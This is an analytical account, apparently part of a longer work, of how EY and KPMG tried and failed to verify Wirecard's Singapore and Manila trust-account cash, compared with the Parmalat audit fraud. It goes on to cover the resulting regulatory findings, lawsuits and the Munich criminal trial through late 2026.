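The highest balance equals the total of Wirecard's payments to the cent. An auditor who traced the money out of Wirecard's bank account would have found genuine transfers of the right amount to the right company. The transfers proved that the money had reached Strategic, and the auditor might have thought that sufficient, but only a statement from Strategic's bank for the last day of the year could have shown whether the money was still there.

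The letters were also addressed to Wirecard, although the auditors had wanted the information. Thilagaratnam admitted that he signed all seven without checking the account or asking what the letters were for. He pleaded guilty to failing to use reasonable diligence as a director, and the court jailed him for four weeks in February 2024.

### Real letters and forged statements

One call to the bank employee named on the Parmalat letter would have exposed it as a forgery. A call to Citadelle would not have helped, because Shanmugaratnam would have truthfully confirmed that the letter was his. The letterhead was Citadelle's, the signatory was its director, and the email came from the firm. Every test of authenticity checks whether the supposed author of a document really produced it, so a genuine letter with a false statement in it passes them all. An auditor can only catch the false statement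 by checking it with someone else who would know, which for the Singapore cash was OCBC.

Some of the later documents seem to have been forgeries. Bellenhaus told the Munich judges that after 2016 he made fake bank statements and balance confirmations on Citadelle's behalf and that Citadelle forwarded them to EY. If this is right, sending the documents through Singapore made them look like outside evidence, although they came from a Wirecard manager in Dubai and therefore from the company being audited. OCBC would have recognised the statements as fakes at once if EY had shown them to the bank. This account of who made the statements depends on Bellenhaus's testimony, and the Singapore convictions concern Citadelle's letters.

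### What EY had for each year

| Accounts for | Papers on the Singapore money | Where they came from | Did EY ask OCBC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Citadelle's denial, then its three letters of 29 March 2016; Strategic's first letter or letters | Citadelle emailed its letters to EY, with wording from Marsalek; Strategic addressed its letters to Wirecard | No |
| 2016 | Citadelle's five letters of March 2017; probably letters from Strategic | Citadelle, on instructions that O'Sullivan passed on | No |
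| 2017 | Probably further letters from Citadelle and Strategic, the last in April 2018 | The two Singapore companies | No |
| 2018 | Balance confirmations from the partner firms and the trustee | The partners and the trustee | Probably not |

The "no" in the last column comes from people with first-hand knowledge who spoke to the Financial Times in June 2020. They said that between 2016 and 2018 EY did not check with OCBC and relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. Someone briefed on the bank's side said that OCBC had received no query from EY about Wirecard in that period. These sources are anonymous, but they agree, and EY took for granted that it went to the trustee when it defended its approach. The sources did not tie the screenshots or the fake statements to particular years. It is less certain that their statement covers the audit of the 2018 accounts, which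 ran into 2019. However, the newspaper reported that the omission lasted "more than three years", which suggests that it does.

A screenshot is the weakest item in this collection because anyone with a browser can change the numbers on a web page before capturing it.

EY says that Singapore's bank secrecy laws obliged it to rely on the trustee for information. This is not very convincing, because a bank in Singapore, as in Germany, may answer an auditor if its customer gives written permission. The customer was the trustee, Citadelle, which claimed to be holding the money for Wirecard, EY's audit client. An honest trustee would have had little reason to refuse permission, and a refusal would have been grounds for suspicion.

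There is also no sign that OCBC would have lied. Singapore's financial regulator fined it in June 2023, along with DBS, Citigroup's local business and the insurer Swiss Life, for breaches connected with Wirecard. But BBC's *Wirecard scandal* reports that the regulator found no "wilful misconduct" by employees at the four firms, and nobody has suggested that OCBC's staff vouched for the balances.

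EY could also have checked, without anyone's permission, whether the trustee was licensed. Singapore requires trust businesses to hold a licence, and the regulator publishes a directory of licensed firms. After the collapse, the regulator stated that Wirecard's trustee was not licensed, according to a headline in The Edge Singapore. The Singapore Police Force's *Update On Investigations And New Charges Relating To Wirecard* (2022) lists both Citadelle and Senjo among the firms under investigation for carrying on a trust business without a licence. The lack of a licence wouldn't have proved that the money was missing, but it would have given EY a good reason to ask why a group with its own bank had left €150 million with a paperwork firm.

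Hansrudi Lenz, a professor of accounting at Würzburg, told the Financial Times that confirmations from third parties were "not sufficient" and that an auditor "needs to have full control over the delivery". He is right about the first point, but the March 2016 letters are a counterexample to the second, because EY received them directly from their author. EY's bigger mistake was to treat Citadelle as the custodian when the cash, if there was any, was at OCBC.

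For the 2018 audit, Wambach found that Wirecard's data were too coarse for anyone to check the individual payments that its partners had supposedly processed. EY therefore seems to have tested the revenue "only indirectly through balance confirmations", as he put it, which came from the partners and the trustee. This was nearly circular, because the sales were supposed to explain where the cash had come from, and the letters about the cash were now the evidence for the sales. EY could have avoided this by checking the payment systems of Senjo and of Al Alam, another partner, where real transactions would have left millions of records, but Wambach found that it did not do so consistently or completely. His findings on 2018 come from a confidential report leaked to the press, and EY said at the time that it had not received a copy.

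Late in 2019, with KPMG's special investigation under way, Wirecard told its auditors that the money had left OCBC for banks in the Philippines.

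## Wirecard: the Manila accounts and the tests that exposed them, 2019 to 2020

According to Wirecard, Citadelle had ended the relationship in the last quarter of 2019 and recommended a law firm in Manila as its successor. A lawyer there named Tolentino now supposedly held the money at BDO Unibank and the Bank of the Philippine Islands (BPI). The German original of KPMG's special report, *Bericht über die unabhängige Sonderuntersuchung* (2020), uses code names for the trustees and banks. Citadelle and OCBC are "Trustee 1" and "Bank 1" in Singapore, while "Trustee 2", "Bank 2" and "Bank 3" are in the Philippines.

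The move made the older balances harder to check. The Manila accounts dated only from December 2019, so even genuine records from there could not confirm the balances for earlier years. If more than a billion euros had left Singapore, OCBC would have had a record of sending it. KPMG asked for OCBC's statements and never got them.

The appointment was also odd. According to KPMG's *Report concerning the independent special investigation* (2020), nobody could produce evidence that Wirecard had checked the law firm's reliability before hiring it, and there was no new written contract. Wirecard's management board did not pass the resolution appointing the firm until 20 February 2020, about two months after the firm had supposedly received the money.

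### KPMG's mandate

Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversees its managers, hired KPMG on 31 October 2019 to investigate accusations in the press. The most damaging accusation concerned third-party acquiring. The *Financial Times* had published internal documents listing 34 supposed customers of one partner firm, and reported that eight had closed by the time their names appeared next to payments in 2017. Another fifteen told the newspaper they had never heard of the partner.

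KPMG kept the right to choose its own procedures. It could also publish the report itself if Wirecard didn't, as KPMG's Alexander Geschonneck told a parliamentary inquiry in November 2020, recorded in the Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 8. Sitzung* (2020). The investigation covered 2016 to 2018. KPMG wanted to trace individual card payments through to the commission they earned and the cash that followed, rather than give an opinion on the accounts as a whole, as EY's audit did.

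### What KPMG asked for and what it got

For the Singapore accounts, KPMG wanted bank statements or a confirmation from OCBC, but it received Citadelle's letters instead. The letters matched Wirecard's books exactly because Wirecard's bookkeepers had copied the balances from them. Each quarter Citadelle confirmed a new total, and the bookkeepers recorded the increase as a single sum, without seeing any individual payment into the account. Comparing the books with the letters could therefore only have caught a copying mistake.

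About €1 billion of supposed payments from the partners had no better support than this. KPMG could trace only €85 million, which the partners had paid into accounts at Wirecard Bank. Even for that sum, the statements came from a subsidiary of the company under investigation. They were evidence that money had arrived, but not that anyone had earned it by processing card payments.

KPMG then tried to reach Citadelle, but only through Wirecard, which reported that Citadelle wasn't responding and did not want to talk because the bad press was hurting its business. Florian Toncar, a member of the inquiry, pointed out that the law firm Fieldfisher had received an answer from Citadelle, which referred it to the new trustee in the Philippines. KPMG never heard from Citadelle directly, so it couldn't tell whether Citadelle was refusing to answer or Wirecard had not passed on the question.

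Wirecard repeatedly answered questions about 2016 to 2018 with material from 2019. When asked who the 34 customers were, the company said the names were only labels, some left over from former customers, and that other companies' sales were now recorded under them. KPMG asked for a list showing which company each label stood for. It received one with 33 companies and found 32 of them in company registers, which showed that they existed but not that they had sent any payments through Wirecard's partner. The list was also for 2019, not 2016 to 2018.

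The transaction data followed the same pattern. Wirecard said that its partners held the records for 2016 and 2017 and had not cooperated, but that it had since moved the business to its own platform. On 15 April 2020 it gave KPMG more than 200 million records for December 2019, covering 863 merchant accounts. KPMG compared them with the partners' statements for that month and found differences of no more than 0.017 percent. It wrote that nothing had so far raised significant doubts about whether the data were authentic.

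If this business never existed, as the insolvency administrator later thought likely, someone invented the records or took them from elsewhere, yet 200 million of them passed KPMG's first tests. Software can generate payment records in any quantity, so a large file is not much harder to fake than a small one, and people who control both the file and the statements can make them agree. KPMG had also planned to match the records with money received in the trust accounts and to ask a sample of merchants to confirm their transactions. The merchants' answers would have been the first evidence in this exercise from outside Wirecard's circle, if KPMG found the merchants' addresses itself.

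Other documents arrived very late. Wirecard had told KPMG that no formal minutes existed for its quarterly meetings with the partners before 2018. But on 23 April 2020, four days before the report came out, EY handed over minutes for 2016 and 2017. KPMG did not test the authenticity of anything delivered after 16 April, and almost everything it had received was an electronic copy in any case.

### The visit to Manila

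KPMG had more success getting documents about the Philippine accounts, but this turned out to be part of the problem. Geschonneck said the first one looked like a printout from an old bank computer and did not name the beneficial owner, the person for whom the trustee held the money. KPMG said this wasn't enough, and another document came, this time with a letterhead. KPMG again explained what was missing, and the documents kept getting better.

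An investigator has to tell a client what is missing, because an honest client needs to know, but a forger can use the same explanation to correct the forgery. KPMG therefore went to Manila to ask in person.

Two members of KPMG's German team and a partner from its Philippine firm made the trip in early March 2020. Marsalek, the Wirecard chief operating officer who had drafted Citadelle's letters, went with them, as did Wirecard's head of compliance and a colleague from finance. Lawyers for the supervisory board joined by phone. Geschonneck did not go, so his account comes from his colleagues and their written record of the visit.

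The investigators were picked up at the airport and went to Tolentino's office. He talked for about an hour, partly about his career and his areas of law. He confirmed that he had opened accounts for Wirecard but couldn't say for which Wirecard companies. He mentioned an opening deposit of about €1,000, gave no balances and promised to send the documents later.

The party then visited two bank branches, one in a shopping centre, and spent only a few minutes in each. At one, a man who introduced himself as the branch manager said there were accounts. At the other, a woman gave much the same answer. She had also appeared briefly at Tolentino's office, and her name was on the first written confirmation, which had arrived weeks earlier. Neither employee handed over a document. When the investigators asked for one, they were told the records were at the bank's head office.

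KPMG's report mentions only one of these conversations, the one on 4 March, in which a branch employee said that the bank was holding the balances for Wirecard. This fits Geschonneck's testimony if the employee named Wirecard but not the particular subsidiaries.

Although the visit looked like a direct check, KPMG reached neither the bank's central records nor staff with no connection to the customer, which are what make a bank's confirmation reliable. The investigators had stood inside real bank branches and spoken to people who worked there, or appeared to, but a branch employee can be mistaken or corrupt. The trustee had evidently brought one of the bank's supposed witnesses to his own office before the investigators met her at the branch, so her word that the earlier letter was genuine would have proved no more than Shanmugaratnam's.

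Geschonneck told the inquiry that an auditor has to control both the question and the answer. But when Toncar asked about KPMG's own contacts with outsiders, Geschonneck said the client had always known about them and had either coordinated them or been present. These contacts included KPMG's interviews with Wirecard's partners, held at the partners' offices in Dubai and the Philippines and in one case by video. In March, two of the partners told KPMG essentially what it had already heard elsewhere, but the accounts would also have matched if the people giving them had agreed on a story beforehand.

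KPMG's investigators recorded that the Manila visit had produced no new evidence, and decided to write to the banks' head offices.

### The letters of March 2020

Within two weeks of the visit, EY had the confirmations KPMG had been asking for, one from each bank, dated 16 and 17 March. Both were addressed to EY and named Wirecard companies as beneficial owners, whereas the account statements that KPMG had received up to 5 March named only the trustee. EY passed scans of the confirmations to KPMG.

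KPMG compared the new letters with the statements and found that, for each of two accounts at one bank, the confirmed balance was exactly €1,000 lower than on the statement. KPMG was told that the trustee had paid in €1,000 of his own money to open each account, so the statement included that sum and the letter about Wirecard's money left it out. This was a good explanation, because Tolentino had mentioned the opening deposits and the statements showed them.

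The explanation was also for money that didn't exist. Checking whether documents agree works well against careless forgers but does little against careful ones. A small discrepancy with a sensible explanation may even make the documents more convincing.

KPMG still refused to rely on the letters. It wanted confirmations sent directly to it by the departments at each bank that normally handled such requests, which the report calls "neutral" offices. These confirmations had not arrived by late April, which the report attributes to the spread of the coronavirus. Lockdowns may have slowed the banks, but they also gave Wirecard another three months.

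### "Neither exist nor do not exist"

In its report of 27 April, KPMG wrote that it could "neither make a statement that the revenues exist" for 2016 to 2018 and were correct in amount, nor state the opposite. It called this an obstacle to the investigation and blamed shortcomings in Wirecard's organisation and, in particular, the partners' unwillingness to cooperate. KPMG had not yet been able to assess the reliability of the Manila letters. It had also asked the management board to sign a final written declaration that the board had provided everything relevant, but the board never did.

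Wirecard presented this as good news. The company announced that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence for the accusations of balance-sheet forgery, Smith reported for Investing.com. A week later, in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), Wirecard claimed that the revenues "have been verified" to the standard of an annual audit. It argued that KPMG had applied unusually strict forensic tests, and that the contracts and balance letters were enough for ordinary accounts.

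KPMG had written that it sometimes applied higher standards than an auditor would, but the test Wirecard failed on the trust accounts, a request for bank confirmation, was a routine one. Geschonneck told the inquiry that KPMG had followed the ordinary German audit standard, PS 302, in asking for the confirmation, and that these were normal procedures for all its clients.

Jens Zimmermann, a Social Democrat on the committee, repeated a remark he had heard there: if KPMG spends half a year trying to confirm that accounts exist and can't, then they don't exist. This is much closer to the truth for a bank balance than as a general rule, since evidence can be missing for many reasons. A trustee with €1.9 billion in the bank can get a statement from the bank's head office, and Wirecard had strong reason to make him get one, because its reputation and its loans depended on the answer. KPMG could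 not publish as a finding the inference that the money didn't exist, but investors could have drawn it themselves on 27 April.

### The test transfer

EY still had to decide whether to sign the 2019 accounts. It demanded a test transfer, in which Wirecard would move part of the money from the trustee's accounts in Manila to an account where EY could see it arrive.

A letter confirming €1.9 billion is no harder to forge than one confirming €1,900, but whoever transfers €100 million must have it. The receiving bank will also make its own record of the payment, and if the auditor chooses a bank that the company doesn't control, that record comes from someone with no reason to lie. Finally, a transfer shows that the company can use the money, which a confirmation of the balance may not.

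Parmalat had faced a similar test by accident in December 2003, when its bond fell due and no forged letter could pay the bondholders.

A test transfer can still mislead an auditor. The company might borrow the money elsewhere, send it through an account with the right name and return it afterwards, so the auditor has to establish which account the payment came from as well as where it arrived. A successful transfer of part of a balance also doesn't prove that the rest exists, though larger transfers are harder to fake with borrowed money.

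The Irish Times' *Wirecard's former top accountant admits forging documents* (2022) reports that von Erffa, Wirecard's head of accounting, admitted forging documents in early 2020 that went to both KPMG and EY. The documents concerned a €50 million payment that Wirecard had received, supposedly from an escrow account. The report of his admission comes from unnamed people familiar with the case, and he denied any part in the wider fraud. If they are right, the money had arrived but the papers about it were forged, so an auditor who looked only at the receiving account would have seen nothing wrong.

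EY demanded a transfer from Manila, but the money never arrived. A trustee holding €1.9 billion in cash would have had no innocent reason for being unable to move some of it.

### June 2020

The other decisive step was getting an answer from the banks' head offices. KPMG had decided to write to them after its visit in March, and Geschonneck understood that EY had done so too. In June the head offices answered and disowned the papers, as Bank of America had done in the Parmalat case.

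On the morning of 18 June, Wirecard announced in *Date for publication of annual and consolidated financial statements 2019 delayed* (2020) that EY had told it there was not enough evidence for the €1.9 billion in the trust accounts, and that there were indications of "spurious balance confirmations". The notice added that someone had provided them "in order to deceive the auditor", according to the South China Morning Post's *German payments firm Wirecard shares plunge as auditor finds US$2.1 billion missing*. Thomson (2020) reported that day in *High-flying German fintech Wirecard plunges as millions go missing* that this was the fourth time Wirecard had postponed its results.

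The shares lost more than 66 percent within minutes before recovering a little. Markus Braun, the chief executive, said it was unclear whether anyone had defrauded Wirecard, and the company announced a criminal complaint against persons unknown, according to Malay Mail (2020). Lenders could call in up to €2 billion of loans if Wirecard failed to publish audited accounts by the next day.

BDO and BPI then publicly denied holding the money. Fortune (2020) reported the explanation that a rogue employee had forged signatures, and that BDO had referred the matter to the Philippine central bank. If a real employee was involved, that person was the "inside man" Brian Fox had warned about, and the auditors needed to ask someone else at the bank.

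On 18 June Wirecard admitted only that its evidence for the €1.9 billion was bad. At 2:48 a.m. on Monday 22 June, its board wrote in *Statement of the Management Board about the current situation of the Company* (2020) that there was a "prevailing likelihood" that the money did not exist. Wirecard filed for insolvency three days later.

These notices are strong evidence against Wirecard, because the company was admitting something that destroyed it, but they don't establish who made each false document. According to BTW Media, a Munich court later voided the 2017 and 2018 accounts without finally deciding whether particular Asian bank confirmations were forgeries.

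Marsalek, who had accompanied KPMG to Manila, had left the country by then. In their dissent from the parliamentary inquiry, *Entwurf Abschlussbericht 3. Untersuchungsausschuss* (2021), the opposition parties FDP, Linke and Grüne criticised the Munich prosecutors for letting him leave. The prosecutors had learned that the Philippine bank papers were apparently forged, and the authorities had already searched Marsalek's home, but nobody summoned him for questioning or stopped him from leaving.

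## Who was held responsible, and how the auditors defend their work

After each collapse, the auditors said that the client had deceived them. Grant Thornton called itself a victim of Parmalat, and EY blamed an elaborate fraud at Wirecard. Both firms did receive forged documents. But Italian prosecutors believed that two of Parmalat's auditors already knew the truth, which would mean that the forgeries had not deceived them.

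### The Grant Thornton partners

Lorenzo Penca was chairman of Grant Thornton's Italian firm, and Maurizio Bianchi was a partner who worked on Parmalat. Italian police arrested both men on 31 December 2003, less than two weeks after Parmalat admitted the shortfall. Prosecutors accused them of helping Parmalat's managers falsify the accounts. Grant Thornton's international organisation expelled the Italian firm in January 2004.

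An Italian court later sentenced one of the firm's partners. The sentence goes well beyond the accusations in Parmalat's own lawsuit, but it does not establish whether the other partner, or the junior staff who put the letter of 6 March in the file, did anything wrong.

The audit file would not have shown whether the auditors were careless or dishonest, because in either case it would have contained the forged letter and no reminder to the bank. What the insiders did in 1999 is more revealing. When Italian law forced Parmalat to change its main auditor that year, they moved the fictitious deals to a company that Grant Thornton would continue to audit. After years of dealing with the firm, they evidently didn't fear it, though perhaps only because they had learned that it was easy to fool.

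Italian courts punished Parmalat's founder, Calisto Tanzi, much more heavily. A Milan court sentenced him to ten years for market rigging in December 2008, and a Parma court sentenced him to eighteen years for fraudulent bankruptcy in December 2010. The supreme court later reduced the first sentence, and appeal judges slightly reduced the second.

Deloitte had a better case than Grant Thornton. It had inherited an arrangement in which another firm audited Bonlat, and it refused to vouch for the Epicurum fund in October 2003. But it had signed the group's accounts for 2002, in which Bonlat's cash was the largest item, apparently without asking Bank of America about that cash. In January 2007 Deloitte agreed to pay Parmalat $149 million to settle the company's suit, so no court decided whether its reliance on Grant Thornton had been reasonable.

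The American investors also wanted to hold liable the international organisations behind the Italian firms that had done the audits. Deloitte's international body argued that its national firms were independent businesses. In January 2009 Judge Kaplan let the investors' claim against it proceed, because a jury could find that the Italian firm had acted as its agent. Later that year, before any jury heard the case, Deloitte settled with the investors for $8.5 million and Grant Thornton for $6.5 million, very small sums compared with a shortfall of billions.

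### Could Parmalat sue over its own fraud?

Enrico Bondi, who took over Parmalat after the collapse, did worse against Grant Thornton than against Deloitte. In September 2009 Kaplan dismissed his claims under a rule called *in pari delicto*, Latin for "in equal fault".

A company can act only through people, so the law usually treats its managers' acts and knowledge as its own. Tanzi and his finance chief ran the fraud, so in law Parmalat ran it too. A court won't normally make one wrongdoer compensate another for something they did together. The law makes an exception when managers act wholly against their company, as when a treasurer steals its cash. The exception didn't help Bondi, because the false accounts had allowed Parmalat to go on borrowing. Insiders stole some of the borrowed money, but the company had received it first.

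The rule is easy to defend when a guilty owner sues his accomplice, but harder when the owner is gone and any damages would go to innocent creditors. It also protects an auditor best when the client's top managers are part of the fraud, which is when outsiders most need the audit. Defenders of the rule usually answer that the people who were deceived can sue the auditor themselves. Parmalat's investors did, though their settlement suggests that such suits may recover little.

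Years of appeals followed Kaplan's decision, largely about whether the case belonged in federal court or in an Illinois state court.

Wirecard's managers also ran the fraud from inside, but the Singapore court that convicted the trustee accepted that Wirecard could be a victim of letters drafted by its own chief operating officer. The rulings don't contradict each other, because the Singapore court was considering a forger's intent and the other court was considering who may claim damages. Still, whether a company counts as deceived by its own managers can decide whether its creditors get anything from the auditor.

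### What the German inquiries found

No court has convicted an EY auditor of helping Wirecard, so EY can argue that it was deceived much more credibly than Grant Thornton's Italian firm could. The evidence against EY is mostly about how it carried out its audits.

The parliamentary inquiry commissioned Martin Wambach, himself an auditor, to examine EY's files. According to the *Financial Times*, which saw his confidential report, he found that EY had missed signs of fraud, had not fully applied professional guidelines and had relied on managers' verbal assurances on key questions. He also criticised EY's indirect testing of the revenue from Wirecard's partners. His report was an expert's opinion, and EY could not cross-examine him as it could have in court.

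In April 2023, Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in the Wirecard audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from accepting new audits of companies of public interest, such as listed companies and banks. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000. The ban probably hurt EY more than the fine did, but the firm could keep its existing clients.

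APAS's decision supports the claim that EY audited badly, but it doesn't show that anyone there knew the money was missing, because a breach of duty can be an honest mistake.

One episode looks worse than carelessness. According to FINANCE's *EY muss Einsicht in Wirecard-Akten gewähren*, EY told Wirecard's finance chief in March 2017 that the company had not properly documented some of its revenue for 2015 and 2016. At the end of the month, EY threatened to qualify its opinion, which would have disclosed to investors that it had reservations about the accounts. A few days later, it gave Wirecard a clean opinion.

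So EY's auditors had noticed that evidence was missing, but something then satisfied them. Citadelle, the Singapore trustee, issued five false letters that same month. Those letters may have helped persuade the auditors, although they were about cash and EY's complaint was about revenue. Wirecard's managers may also have produced other documents, or simply persuaded the auditors in conversation.

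Wirecard's insolvency administrator, Michael Jaffé, sued the company's auditor, EY, for its files. EY argued that professional law protected its internal working papers, though it had already handed files to the parliamentary inquiry. A Stuttgart court ruled for Jaffé in November 2022, and Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof), largely agreed on 11 December 2025. SZA, a law firm that has represented the administrator in another case, says auditors must now disclose the contents of their audit files to the company they audited and let it inspect them. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Urteil III ZR 438/23* (2026) shows that both sides had appealed and that the judges changed the Stuttgart rulings in part, so Jaffé did not get everything he had asked for.

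### EY's answers

EY has said it was the target of a sophisticated global fraud, an explanation PYMNTS repeats in its report on the lawsuits. When Wirecard collapsed, EY also said that even extensive audit procedures may not uncover a fraud in which several parties collude.

There was a conspiracy, and the Singapore convictions prove part of it. EY wrote to the trustee, who lied in his reply and had outside help with its wording. An auditor promises only reasonable assurance, and even a careful one will sometimes miss a well-run fraud.

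But no one has shown that anybody at OCBC, the bank where Citadelle supposedly kept the money, was ready to confirm a false balance. EY instead asked the people who were prepared to lie. Price Waterhouse had offered a similar defence over McKesson & Robbins. The SEC answered in 1940 that the auditors should have looked for proof that didn't come from the conspirators, and that answer applies to EY too.

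The deception was not especially sophisticated. In March 2016, the trustee first answered that he held no money for Wirecard, and EY could have detected the deception just by taking that answer seriously.

The account legally belonged to the trustee, Citadelle, so EY's second defence is that Citadelle was the right party to ask. That is true for the question of whose money it was, but only OCBC's records could show whether the money was there.

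EY also points to Singapore's bank secrecy laws, although Citadelle could have lifted the secrecy by giving permission. EY apparently never sent OCBC a request, so the bank had none to refuse. If Citadelle had withheld permission, EY would have had to look for other evidence of the €150 million.

The events of 2020 further weaken the secrecy argument. The Philippine accounts also supposedly belonged to a trustee, yet the banks' head offices disowned the confirmations. A bank can tell an auditor that it did not write a confirmation without revealing anything about a real customer's savings.

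If EY had written to OCBC in spring 2016, the bank would therefore probably have either reported no such balance or declined to answer. If it had declined, EY would have had to explain in its file why it believed the trustee anyway. Wirecard might have responded by claiming to have moved the money to a bank where a clerk would help it, as it seems to have done later in Manila, and that could have kept the fraud going for another year. But the company would have had to do this in a hurry, with the accounts due and its auditor already suspicious, and the missing sum was then less than a tenth of what it became.

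### The claims against EY

In December 2023, Jaffé sued EY in Stuttgart for €1.5 billion in damages. According to GEA's *Wirecard-Insolvenzverwalter fordert 1,5 Mrd. Euro von EY* (2023), he accuses the firm of years of systematic failure in its audits for 2015 to 2019 and says that a proper audit would have exposed the affair early and prevented the losses. EY denies liability, and no judgment in this suit had become public by December 2026.

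Jaffé says EY violated its duties often, seriously and "consciously". In the years in question, German law limited what a listed company could recover from a negligent auditor to €4 million per audit, but the limit did not apply to intentional breaches. If EY was only careless, Jaffé would therefore get only a small part of the €1.5 billion he is claiming.

He also has to prove causation, by showing that a refusal by EY to sign would have stopped the fraud. A court may accept this more readily for the later years than for 2015. Wirecard was insolvent a week after EY refused to sign in June 2020, but by then KPMG had spent six months looking for the money without finding it, and the company's lenders were watching closely. In 2016, a qualified opinion might have lowered the share price but left the company in business.

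Shareholders are also suing EY, mainly because nobody else can pay. Kurier's *Milliarden-Betrug bei Wirecard* puts their losses at €24 billion, spread over some 50,000 people. They won't get much from Wirecard itself. In November 2025 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that deceived shareholders rank behind the company's ordinary creditors, whose claims far exceed the roughly €650 million left in the estate, according to Haufe's *Wirecard*. The court reasoned that the shareholders' claims were too closely tied to their position as owners. The investment manager who brought the case had claimed about €9.8 million and had won on this point in a lower court in Munich.

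nachrichten.at's *Wirecard-Aktionäre* reports that by February 2025, investors had brought about 8,500 individual suits and another 19,000 people had registered claims. Together, these could total €8.5 billion. German courts can settle the questions such suits share in a single model case, which binds the others. Investors hoped to use a model case against EY.

Bavaria's highest court refused to let investors pursue EY through the model case. The case covered only claims about false information given to the capital market, and the judges held that Wirecard's managers, rather than EY, had published the accounts with EY's opinion attached. The model claimant, a bank employee who had lost half a million euros, appealed along with 1,076 other investors. *Wirecard-Skandal*, a dpa-AFX report from October 2026, says the Federal Court of Justice rejected every appeal.

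EY has escaped the model case because investors received its audit opinion through Wirecard, the same client through which EY had received the papers it relied on.

The ruling doesn't clear EY. Investors can still sue it separately for breaching its duties as an auditor, and their lawyers say they are pleased about this. Schirp Schmidt-Morsbach's *Anlegerklagen in Sachen Wirecard* (2026) says that the suspended suits can now resume and that people who had only registered a claim have three months to bring their own. The law firm hopes to finish everything in 2027. Radomsky was less optimistic in *Dämpfer für Wirecard-Aktionäre*, writing that the decision was one of two within days that had reduced the chances of thousands of shareholders.

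Radomsky's reading seems closer to the truth. Even the lawyers acknowledge in their statement the court's remark that EY is liable to these investors only if it harmed them intentionally and in a way that offends good morals. They say the evidence against EY is "overwhelming" and meets this standard. A court may agree, since German judges can sometimes infer intent from extreme recklessness, but APAS's finding of a breach won't be enough. The investors will need to show what EY's auditors thought when they signed, and the events of March 2017 will probably be central to that.

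Lenders are also suing the auditor. The law firm Glade Michel Wirtz (2026) describes a separate claim by a bank that had lent to Wirecard. The lower courts put the suit on hold until the model case was over, but the Federal Court of Justice ruled in February 2026 that they should not have done so.

The rest of the model case is against Braun and others with little money left, and it has moved slowly. Some parties accused the court's new president, Reinhard Röttle, of bias because he had supervised the prosecutors who investigated Wirecard. The court rejected the bias motions in May 2026, according to finanzen.at's *Wirecard-Verfahren* (2026), but it allowed an appeal and could take only urgent steps in the meantime.

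### Braun's version

Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been in custody since July 2020. He went on trial in Munich in December 2022 alongside Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran Wirecard's Dubai subsidiary, and Stephan von Erffa, the former head of accounting. Prosecutors accuse the three of inventing business worth billions and deceiving the banks that lent Wirecard money. Bellenhaus has largely confirmed the charges, while Braun and von Erffa deny taking part.

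Braun accepts that there was a huge fraud but says he was among its victims. He says the partners in Asia did process payments and earn large profits, but that Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer, and his helpers stole them. Verlagshaus Jaumann's *Wirecard* reports that Braun's lawyer, Theres Kraußlach, claimed Marsalek and Bellenhaus had been diverting billions since 2013 at the latest. She cited many payments to companies that the two men allegedly controlled and asked the court to trace the payments.

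The forged bank papers fit both this version and the prosecution's, because someone who had stolen the €1.9 billion would need false confirmations to hide that it was missing, just as someone who had invented it would. In either case, EY would have learned that the money wasn't there if it had asked OCBC.

Other evidence can distinguish between the two. If profits were stolen, a real business must first have earned them, and a card business of this size would have left records with merchants, card networks and banks that Marsalek didn't control. Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess* reports that Judge Markus Födisch said in September 2026 that the court had found "no indications whatsoever" of real business with the partners. He also said that the investigation had found no sign of the supposed theft, and he called Braun's account speculation.

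Söller's *Wirecard-Prozess* quotes the criminal law professor Frank Saliger, who also finds the defence unconvincing because the administrator examined the company's figures and concluded that the Asian business had never existed. The administrator is suing people over the collapse, so he isn't neutral, but he has had full access to what Wirecard left behind. cash.ch's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* reports that he has found no trace of the missing money, while Braun still insists that he firmly believed it existed.

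Wirecard sent €54.7 million to Strategic Corporate Investments in Singapore, and from there it went to other parties, so there is some basis for suspecting that insiders diverted funds. But the money came from Wirecard's own bank account, so the transfer doesn't show that the partners had ever earned anything.

Braun's lawyer also points out that neither EY nor the financial regulator BaFin noticed the fraud, but this is only weak evidence that Braun didn't know about it. EY based its opinion on what Wirecard's managers, their partners and the trustee had supplied, so the opinion gave him hardly any independent reason to believe the money existed. He was also in a much better position than an auditor to ask his own colleagues about it. The court has yet to decide whether he knew.

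Prosecutors dropped some of the charges in February 2025 at the court's suggestion. *Ankläger lassen einige Vorwürfe im Wirecard-Prozess fallen* (cash.ch) explains that German law caps the combined sentence at 15 years, so proving every charge would have lengthened the trial but not the sentence. The main remaining accusation is that the defendants used false figures to defraud a group of lenders led by Commerzbank, so a conviction may not establish who made each of the false confirmations. For sentencing, the judges have been working with a loss of at least €747 million, well below the €3 billion in the indictment.

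Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard*, a dpa report from 3 December 2026, the 298th day of the trial, gives the latest timetable. Prosecutors were due to make their closing argument and propose sentences the following Thursday, and the judges planned to give their verdict on 14 January 2027, though this date could change. According to the report, acquittals are out of the question after what the judges have said. The court had earlier indicated a sentence of ten to fifteen years for Braun. If it convicts him, it could also confiscate almost €39 million from him, about €6 million from Bellenhaus and more than €600,000 from von Erffa. However, the judges' remarks are not a verdict, and the losing side could still appeal.

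### Fees, doubts and other firms' signatures

Many people attribute audit failures to the fact that companies pay their own auditors. An auditor who challenges the managers may lose the client and its fees. Every audit firm in these two cases worked under this arrangement, and some of the evidence fits this explanation well.

EY's reversal in March 2017 is the obvious example. FINANCE also mentions that EY carried out a forensic investigation for Wirecard, separate from its audit, which covered some of the same doubtful revenue. Wirecard was paying EY to investigate accounts on which EY would then give an opinion. If the investigation had found a fraud, EY would have had to explain its earlier clean opinions and would probably have lost a fast-growing client. Grant Thornton had already lost Parmalat's group audit in 1999, and its remaining work for Parmalat depended on the subsidiaries that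 the insiders had let it keep.

None of this proves what the auditors were thinking. No one at EY wrote, in any email on the public record, that the firm signed to keep the client. New documents from Wirecard, rather than concern about fees, could have ended EY's doubts in 2017, and an overworked auditor with a deadline may accept a poor explanation just to finish the work.

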